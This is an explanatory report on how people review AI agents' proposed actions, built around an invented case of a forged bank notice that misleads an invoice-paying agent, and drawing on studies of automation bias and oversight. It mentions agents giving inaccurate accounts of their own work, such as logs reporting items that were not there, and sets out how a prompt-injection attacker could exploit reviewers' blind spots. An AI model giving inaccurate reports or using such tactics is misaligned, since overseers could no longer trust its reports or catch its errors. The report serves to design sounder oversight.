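The company should also report the results separately for different kinds of attack and reviewer. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed the decisions of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. They caution that common ways of assessing such aids can miss cases where the aid makes decisions worse. An agent's requests might likewise help clerks with typing mistakes but mislead them about forged notices, with little change in the average result.

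### How many cases a test needs

A reviewer who catches all of the first 20 attacks may still have a fairly high miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching *n* attacks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attacks caught with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
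|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

To show a miss rate under 5%, a reviewer has to catch 59 attacks without a miss. If the company decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs 93 attacks in total to support the same conclusion.

Only attacks that fooled the agent count towards the 59. At the rate in the invoice example, where the agent fell for one attack in five, the company would need about 295 attacks to produce them. If a better agent fell for one in fifty, the company would need about 2,950. Testing the reviewer therefore takes more attacks as the agent improves. The company could save successful attacks from many test runs, but the set would go out of date as the agent changed.

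The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent. Testing 59 versions of one forged notice, with different supplier names, is closer to testing one attack 59 times. Similarly, 59 catches by the most careful clerk in the department are weak evidence of how well the other clerks would do.

The four-arm test needs more reviewers. With 100 in each arm and the results above, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points for both the effect of the page and the effect of the request, so both would be clear. The margin for the interaction would be about 17 points, far too wide to detect a 5-point difference. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 1,200 reviewers in each arm, which few organisations could manage.

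Showing that a person and a model fail independently is harder still. In a worked example by Amoei and colleagues, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8% of them, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so the observed rate is about twice that. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate.

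Even if a pair's errors were independent, the pair would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. With 1,000 cases, the hospital would expect about seven shared errors, too few to rule out a rate above the limit. Most companies would do better to collect cases that fooled the agent and measure how often the reviewer misses those errors.

### Counting false rejections

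A clerk who rejected every change of bank details would never approve a fraudulent one, so the company also has to measure the false rejection rate on genuine changes. It can't use the 800 invoices on which the agent resisted the attack, because the agent didn't propose a change for the clerk to approve.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell two things apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before raising an alarm. Suppose one clerk misses 10% of bad requests and rejects 10% of good ones, while another misses 2% and rejects 35%. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d*′, is about 2.6 for the first clerk and 2.4 for the second. The second clerk is slightly worse at telling good requests from bad, but misses fewer bad ones because they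 need less evidence to reject a request. Comparing misses alone would therefore make the second clerk look much better.

Edakoth and colleagues report that participants in the face recognition study leaned the same way, rejecting about a third of the genuine matches. Nine of the twelve pairs each participant saw were of different people, which may have encouraged them to answer "different", and the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. If clerks rejected genuine bank changes at that rate, about 33 of every 100 suppliers who had really moved banks would have a payment held up.

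Genuine changes also help interpret the four-arm test. If showing the agent's request raised acceptance of false changes from 10% to 35% and of genuine ones from 70% to 95%, the request would be making clerks more willing to approve any change. The attacker would still benefit, but fixing the wording of one misleading request wouldn't solve the problem.

Tests with planted errors often don't measure false rejections. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the systems may also have raised many mistaken objections to reach the combined figure. It is also unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak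 had deleted information, so the score can depend heavily on the mix of errors.

Human baselines can also be poor. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether false statements or omissions. The 10% miss rate on ordinary errors in the invoice example may be optimistic.

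### Why rare attacks are easier to miss

Every invoice in the 1,000-invoice test contains an attack, but a clerk in a real accounts department might see one attack in several thousand invoices. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

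*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of baggage. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one (their criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices.

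The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Accounts clerks seldom get feedback so quickly, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them. Reading a bank notice is also a different task from searching an image, so we shouldn't apply the exact figures to invoices.

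Inattention may contribute too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If inattention is also the main reason clerks miss things, giving them fewer requests to check at a time may help more than telling them to be more suspicious.

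A test with many attacks will therefore probably make reviewers look more vigilant than they are at work. The company can get a more realistic figure by planting occasional attacks among genuine requests and blocking the payment if a clerk approves one. But if one request in a hundred contains an attack that fooled the agent, clerks have to review 5,900 requests to see 59 attacks. Planting attacks more often shortens the test but makes the clerks more alert.

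Planted attacks might also keep reviewers alert, which would be a reason to keep planting them after the test. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets when they became rare again. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines a similar remedy, but notes that the tendency to miss rare targets has proved hard to reduce and also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

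The difficulty of the attacks matters as well as their number. In an illustrative example by Strigini and colleagues, 20% of the cancers in a trial are difficult to detect, compared with 10% in ordinary screening. Their figures imply that, of the cancers the software fails to mark, a reader misses 61% in the trial but 46% in ordinary screening, even though the reader and the software perform the same on each kind of cancer in both settings. A company that tests its clerks only on its most sophisticated forgeries may overestimate how many ordinary frauds will get through. It should report miss rates for crude and sophisticated attacks separately, then weight them by how often it expects each.

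### Why approval rates and confidence are poor evidence

Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests to change bank details in a year, and two are fraudulent. A perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of the requests, and one who approves everything unread approves 100%. A manager looking at the approval rate could hardly tell the two reviewers apart, and might prefer the second because they cause fewer delays.

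It is a warning sign if a reviewer never disagrees with the agent over a long period. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it. Rejecting some requests doesn't prove much either, since the rejected requests may all have been genuine.

Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. A clerk who counts the forged bank notice twice may also feel sure. Confidence ratings are useful only if the company compares them with the right answers, for example by checking whether clerks who say they are 90% sure are wrong about one time in ten on the cases that fooled the agent.

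## When to show reviewers the AI's answer

In the invented four-arm test, a forged bank notice on its own persuaded 30% of clerks, and adding the agent's request raised that to 60%. The company can't stop an attacker from forging notices, but it can decide when its clerks see the request. It can show them the request at the start, as an ordinary approval form does. It can ask them to record which account they think the supplier uses before it shows them the agent's answer. Or it can have two clerks check each change and show the request to only one of them.

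If the clerk sees the agent's request before answering, they anchor on its account number, and automation bias makes them more likely to stop checking early. If the clerk answers first, they anchor on their own answer instead. This weakens the agent's influence, but confirmation bias may lead the clerk to defend a wrong answer when the agent is right. A clerk who never sees the request can't be anchored by it, but gets no help from the agent.

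### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of the bias. *Weak automation bias* means following an automated system without consulting available contrary evidence, as when a clerk approves the new account without opening the supplier's contract. *Strong automation bias* means following the system even after attending to that evidence, as when the clerk opens the contract, sees a different account number and approves anyway because the agent is usually right.

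Both terms apply only when a person can check the evidence in practice, so neither describes a clerk who has no time to check or can't open the contract.

Error rates alone often can't show which form occurred. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which a checklist wrongly called for shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% shut that engine down despite contrary instrument readings, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Some may never have looked at the instruments, while others may have looked but trusted the checklist more.

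Showing reviewers the AI's answer early can discourage them from looking for themselves. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Asking clerks to judge first should therefore help against weak automation bias, since they have to look at something before they can answer. Judging first does less against strong automation bias, because a clerk can find the right account and then abandon it when the agent disagrees.

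### Checking an answer that is already on the screen

The largest of these experiments tested the ordinary arrangement, in which the AI's answer comes first. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, and the workers had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled every error. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

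Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong cell, such as another year's. They caught only 31% of errors that they had to spot by applying one of the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were on the screen the whole time.

Too much trust in the AI doesn't fully explain the low figure. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct reading of one table, which they could confirm only by knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. They were therefore bad at applying difficult rules whether the AI was right or wrong, and telling them to be more suspicious would have made them reject correct readings more often.

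Beck and colleagues also had no group that read the tables without suggestions, and none that saw the same suggestions labelled as coming from a person. So their results show how many errors reviewers missed, but not how many they missed because an AI had supplied the answer.

The experiment tested several things that might make reviewers more careful. The first three AI readings were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half, but this made no clear difference to how people handled the remaining seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% also made no clear difference, although it was only £0.75.

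Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier. The sceptics among them missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct readings. People who spent longer on the task also missed fewer errors and rejected more correct readings.

Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a reading. The extra work made them reject fewer readings, so they missed more errors but made fewer false rejections. Their accuracy was about the same as the other group's (68% compared with 66%, a difference that disappeared in a fuller analysis). Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct the ones it rejects. In the accounts department, a clerk should be able to hold a payment with one click and leave a colleague to find the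 right account.

### The same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, compared suggestions attributed to a human with suggestions attributed to an automated system. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in their own subject, with each of its five parts already labelled correct or incorrect. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the exercise 5 out of 10, and others that an automated grading system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

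The suggested mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four parts were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct and the fair mark was 2. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. The figures for the lenient version come from the news site Silicon Canals' account of the paper.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
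|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh errors, the teachers corrected the AI less than they corrected a colleague. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger with the AI label, based on a regression with control variables that estimates a difference of 0.30 points. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient errors, the gap was slightly smaller with the AI label, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.685).

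The label made less difference than the suggestion itself seems to have made. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair mark, the harsh averages would mean that 46% kept a colleague's mark and 53% kept the AI's. Teachers anchored on a wrong number from either source, even though a short count of ticks gave the right one. An accounts department that replaced its agent with a junior clerk would still have most of this problem. (No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the study can't say exactly how much of the gap was anchoring.)

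Goulas and colleagues think teachers read harshness as a sign of competence. In the harsh version, the AI label widened the gap partly through teachers' views of the grader's ability. But the teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, and someone who has just left a mark unchanged has a reason to think well of the grader.

In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), one of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, said that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant. This and the finding that sceptics missed fewer errors in the emissions study can both be true, because Megalokonomou was comparing teachers' average opinion of AI with their average behaviour, while Beck and colleagues compared people with different opinions. Teachers could be sceptical as a group and still defer to a harsh mark, even if the most sceptical deferred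 least.

A company also should not choose its reviewers by age or confidence with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes younger and more technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. But as Silicon Canals points out, some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the study doesn't establish that these groups really differed.

If accounts clerks also take strictness for competence, an attacker might benefit from presenting the change of account as a precaution. The forged notice could say that the supplier's old account has been compromised and that customers must stop using it immediately. The agent would then seem to be protecting the company. Nobody has tested this on clerks, but such a notice would be easy to add to a set of planted attacks.

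### Discounting the AI while counting it twice

Teachers gave a wrong suggestion too much weight, but other professionals give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the chance that patients had certain chest conditions, with and without an AI's prediction. Judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

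When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their estimates closer to those predictions and took about 4% longer, but they were no more accurate on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. More evidence would never make a person less accurate on average if they combined it correctly.

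To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. It works in log-odds, as in the earlier discussion of double counting:

final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's prediction favours the condition being present. Radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26, much lower than the weight they gave their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. But in the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came largely from the same X-ray. This is correlation neglect, and it can push a judgement in the wrong direction.

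Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account, it may be a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as fresh evidence will raise the estimate instead, because 30% is higher than the 10% base rate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, in 22.5% of assessments, treating the prediction as fresh evidence and allowing for the overlap would move the radiologist's estimate in opposite directions. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists less accurate.

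The same formula shows what might happen when a clerk and an agent have both read a tampered page. In the earlier example, counting the forged notice twice raised a clerk's confidence from 80% to 94%. A clerk who used the radiologists' weights would reach only about 83% (odds of 4.9 to 1), because discounting the agent's answer cancels most of the double counting.

This protection is weak if the agent sounds certain. Suppose the clerk reads in the request that the agent has "fully verified" the account, and takes that as 100-to-1 evidence. With the same weights, the clerk's odds rise to about 11 to 1, or 92%, which is enough for someone who wanted to be 90% sure. These weights describe radiologists looking at numerical predictions, so the example illustrates how the two errors interact and is not a prediction of what clerks will do.

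### What judging first can and can't do

When a reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's, the company can see what the AI changed. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates, but in the other 38 the experts replaced a correct judgement with the AI's error.

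These 38 cases, about 7% of the total, show strong automation bias because the experts had already examined the sample and judged it correctly. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the errors larger. If the experts had ignored the AI in all 67 cases, they would have avoided 38 harmful changes and lost 29 useful ones, so hiding the AI's answer would have been only slightly better than showing it.

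An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, found a larger effect. Participants studied another player's record, judged how likely that player was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from a supposed expert had no significant effect. Many participants therefore acted against a judgment they had already formed, although a game with a stranger is very different from checking an invoice.

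The two experiments show that judging first doesn't eliminate the AI's influence, but not how much it reduces that influence, because neither compared judging first with seeing the AI's answer first. The radiology study doesn't settle this either. In one of its three designs, 35 radiologists read 50 cases alone and then again with the AI, but Agarwal and colleagues caution that this design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look.

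A clerk who judges first does some of the work that the agent was supposed to save. The radiologists took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, and reading every case twice could nearly double that. A company can limit this extra work by asking clerks to judge first only on changes of bank details, which are rare and can be very expensive to get wrong.

The wording of the question can also reveal the agent's answer before the clerk gives one, as in "Is the new account correct?" The form should instead have the clerk enter the account number from the signed contract, and only then show the agent's number beside it. The system should save the clerk's first answer so that nobody can edit it. If the clerk then switches to the agent's number, the form can ask what evidence, other than the agent's request, justified the change.

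### Warnings, reflection and training

Warning reviewers that AI makes mistakes is much easier. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with an invented medical task. People classified pictures of tissue by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI label above each picture was right 50 times out of 60, but always wrong for one mixture of cells. The table shows how often people misclassified that mixture while the label was visible.

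| Experiment | People | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told that the AI is wrong 20% of the time | 175 | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2: told that AI can be biased and make errors | 198 | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3: same warning as in experiment 2 | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two experiments make warnings look quite useful. In the first, some people learned instead that the AI was right 80% of the time, the same information, and they made errors on 20% of these pictures. The warnings also didn't seem to increase false rejections, since warned participants did no worse when the AI was right.

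In the third experiment, however, the warning made almost no difference, and people with the AI made about eight times as many errors on these pictures as people without it. The AI helped with a different mixture that people found difficult, cutting errors from 13% to 3–5%. Across all 60 pictures, people made errors about 6% of the time with the AI and 3% without it.

More than 80% of the participants with the AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. People can evidently know roughly how often an AI is wrong without knowing which answers to reject.

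Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and had everyone continue alone. On the pictures the AI used to get wrong, people who had worked with it without a warning still made errors 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had the AI. The researchers conclude that the warning made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. This is plausible, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant. The lingering errors give companies a reason not to treat a clerk's judgement as independent just because the agent's answer is hidden today, since a clerk who has approved the agent's requests for months may have learned its mistakes.

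Forced reflection is more demanding than a warning. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines" and "defeaters", tools that add friction so that people think critically about a recommendation before following it. They predict that these tools will reduce both forms of automation bias. Where the friction is placed may matter, because people in the emissions study rejected less when rejecting took extra work. Asking clerks to justify an approval on a form might have the opposite effect, with fewer misses and more false rejections.

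Paying reviewers for accuracy hasn't helped much so far. A $120 bonus for accurate radiologists did not significantly change the effect of the AI, which makes it less likely that the £0.75 bonus in the emissions study did little because it was too small.

There is little evidence on whether training helps. The radiologists watched a video about the AI, studied 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. They also learned that it used only the X-ray, which was what they needed to know to realise that its evidence overlapped with theirs, but they still double-counted the shared evidence. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's article that people need to learn how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. The researchers are developing a course for teachers based on this idea, but had reported no results by August 2026.

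### Honest errors and planted ones

Most of these studies used errors that resembled ordinary mistakes and had no attacker trying to deceive the reviewer. The emissions tables, the ticks on the exercise and the cells in the picture were genuine, so a reviewer who checked them carefully enough could find the right answer. If an attacker has forged the bank notice, a reviewer who carefully checks the supplier's website will be misled.

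The results therefore apply best to the relayed route. A clerk who checks the page before reading the agent's request has a good chance of catching an attack that relies on hidden white text. Judging first also makes sense when the agent's notes are poisoned but the contract is intact. It doesn't help against a convincing notice that the clerk reads directly. It could make the double-counted route worse, because a clerk who has concluded from the page that the supplier changed banks may take the agent's agreement as confirmation.

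The miss rates probably don't transfer. More than half of the scored emissions readings and a sixth of the AI's tissue labels were wrong, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Also, an attacker who knew that reviewers caught 82% of wrong digits and 31% of broken rules would avoid changing digits and look for a company rule that clerks find hard to apply, such as who may authorise a change of bank.

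### Showing the answer to only one of two reviewers

The radiology study indirectly supports having one reviewer work without seeing the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given how their radiologists actually behaved. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. A company that wants a human to check every change of bank details can't leave any to the agent alone, but it can have one clerk work without seeing the agent's answer.

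The invented figures for a tampered page and for genuine changes illustrate the trade-off. Suppose two clerks must both approve a change, and they err independently on any given case.

| Arrangement | False changes approved | Genuine changes held up |
|---|---|---|
| One clerk, who sees the request | 60% | 5% |
| One clerk, who doesn't | 30% | 30% |
| Two clerks, both see it | 36% | 10% |
| Two clerks, only one sees it | 18% | 34% |
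| Two clerks, neither sees it | 9% | 51% |

Showing the request to only one of two clerks halves the number of false changes that get through, compared with showing it to both. But it delays about a third of genuine changes and takes twice as much staff time as a single review. The delay may be tolerable if a phone call to the number in the signed contract can settle each disagreement. More than 18% of false changes would be approved if the same forgeries tend to fool both clerks.

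The company can do better by also giving the second clerk different evidence. A clerk who works from the signed contract and never opens the supplier's page might accept the false change only 10% of the time, the same rate as clerks who saw a clean page. In that case, both clerks would approve 6% of false changes instead of 18%.

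## What to put in front of the reviewer

Many approval screens show a bare request to approve, the agent's summary, a step-by-step record, a list of the agent's assumptions, the original source, or a mix of these. They don't show independent evidence, such as the signed contract.

| What the clerk sees | Direct route | Relayed route | Double-counted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | Closed | Open, with no reasons to examine | Closed unless the clerk looks up the page |
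| Agent's summary | Closed | Open | Open if the clerk checks the same page without knowing the agent used it |
| Step-by-step record | Open if it includes copies of the page | Open | Narrower if the clerk notices which page the agent used |
| List of assumptions | Closed | Narrower if the list admits that nobody confirmed the notice | Narrower for the same reason |
| Original source alone | Open | Closed | Closed until the clerk sees the agent's answer |

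No row in the table closes all three routes, because all the material listed comes from the forged page or from an agent misled by it. Showing the reviewer both the source and the summary opens all three.

### Bare requests

A request such as "Update supplier record?" keeps the clerk from seeing the forged notice, but it leaves out the old account, the new one and the agent's reason for changing it. An attacker may also be able to influence the text of a request, a danger that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises.

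People catch few dangerous permission requests when they review them one after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an AI agent. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers rejected it and 86.4% missed it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands.

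The testers would also have been a poor backup for that check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands the check allowed (5%) and 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). However, Anthropic published the test to justify replacing approval prompts with the automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The announcement gives no false rejection rate for either the people or the check.

Anthropic reports that in normal use, people reject 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans its agent proposes. Plans may get more attention, but people can also reject one because they want something different. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a step. For example, a clerk who approves a plan to update the supplier's details and pay the invoice hasn't seen the account number.

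An online game provides weaker evidence. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers about 40,000 plays, in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. They missed 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, such as deleting everything on a computer, and 35% of commands that went beyond their proper scope, such as reading stored login details. They also blocked some harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files.

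The players chose to take part, were in a hurry and knew to expect threats, which made up about a third of the commands, so their miss rates are weak evidence about accounts clerks. The pattern of misses may be more useful. Players did best when the danger was obvious from the command itself. The command they missed most often ran a script with an innocent name, and 64.7% of players approved it even though a log just above the prompt showed what the script did. A change of bank details is also hard to judge from the request, because a fraudulent account number looks like any other.

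Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

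Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed, were less likely to wave through four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may be more likely to use one. A form for changing bank details can work like a diff by showing the old and new account numbers side by side.

### Summaries and long records

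The reasons a summary gives the clerk come from the agent itself. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who often treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work and skimmed the rest. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched. But matching answers don't rule out manipulation, because two agents that had read the same forged bank notice would also agree.

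The obvious alternative is to show the reviewer everything the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. The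 relayed route works the same way, except that someone plants the error deliberately.

The second study compared three shorter displays, with the full record still available. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 with the cited summary and 15 with the specification. But the tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

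For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
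|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The miss rate was 46% with both displays, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false rejections. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but with so few participants this could be chance (the 95% confidence interval for the effect includes zero). They were also more confident with the new display when they accepted a wrong answer, though the confidence interval for that effect only just excludes zero.

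That rise matters because low confidence had been a useful warning. With the original display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so an organisation could have sent low-confidence approvals for a second look. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both.

The checklist may have contributed. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent mistakenly reported as met got a green tick. In the invoice case, the clerk would see a tick beside "new account confirmed". Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. The most useful assumption for the clerk to see would be that the bank notice on the supplier's website is genuine, but an agent that has accepted the notice as genuine might not list that assumption.

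### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at the job. If so, better displays will achieve less. In their account, an agent produces more than its user can follow and keeps asking for permission, so the user stops paying attention. With long use, people also do less of the work themselves and lose the skills to spot mistakes. Developers may then train new agents on careless approvals, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

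Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users stop looking closely at what they approve. The company's later test supports this. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

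The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, but neither group was overseeing an agent. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which describe how developers review agents now but can't show whether they used to do it better. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't report a case of it.

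Some evidence points the other way. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been shifting their attention to where they thought it mattered. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study missed errors in sessions of only an hour, so poor oversight doesn't require months of decline.

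Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools won't solve the problem, because explanations still depend on the reader's attention and no display can make up for an exhausting workload. The identical miss rates in the third study fit that argument. An organisation should therefore also limit how long people review requests and, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, keep anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on paying invoices quickly shouldn't approve changes to bank details.

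### Evidence the attacker can't change

The approval screen needs at least one piece of evidence that neither the attacker nor the agent can alter. For the invoice, this is the account number in the signed contract and the supplier's phone number. Ordinary software should fetch both from the company's contract records, because a misled agent might copy the wrong number or report that the account on the invoice matches the one in the contract when it doesn't. The agent should not have permission to edit those records.

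The screen should label every other claim with its source and whether an outsider could have written it. If the agent found the new account on the supplier's website and then saved it in its notes, the screen should count the website and the notes as one source. This makes it much easier for the reviewer to spot when one source has been counted twice.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a system that could supply such labels. It groups the evidence of what an agent did and links each item to its original location. Code makes the links without calling a language model, so they don't depend on the agent's account of its sources. In tests on software projects, the system helped eight AI models find consequential decisions and the evidence for them in most settings. Sun and colleagues mainly tested AI monitors, so the benefit to human reviewers is still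 uncertain.

Labels can also give people false reassurance. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A clerk may therefore read "Source: supplier's website" as evidence for the new account. The label "Only source: supplier's website. Not confirmed by phone" is harder to misread.

### Limiting what one approval allows

Some manipulations will still get through, so the company should limit the damage a wrong approval can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company caps refunds in software instead of relying on the worker to detect every lie. OpenAI recommends similar limits for agents because filters usually miss well-made attacks.

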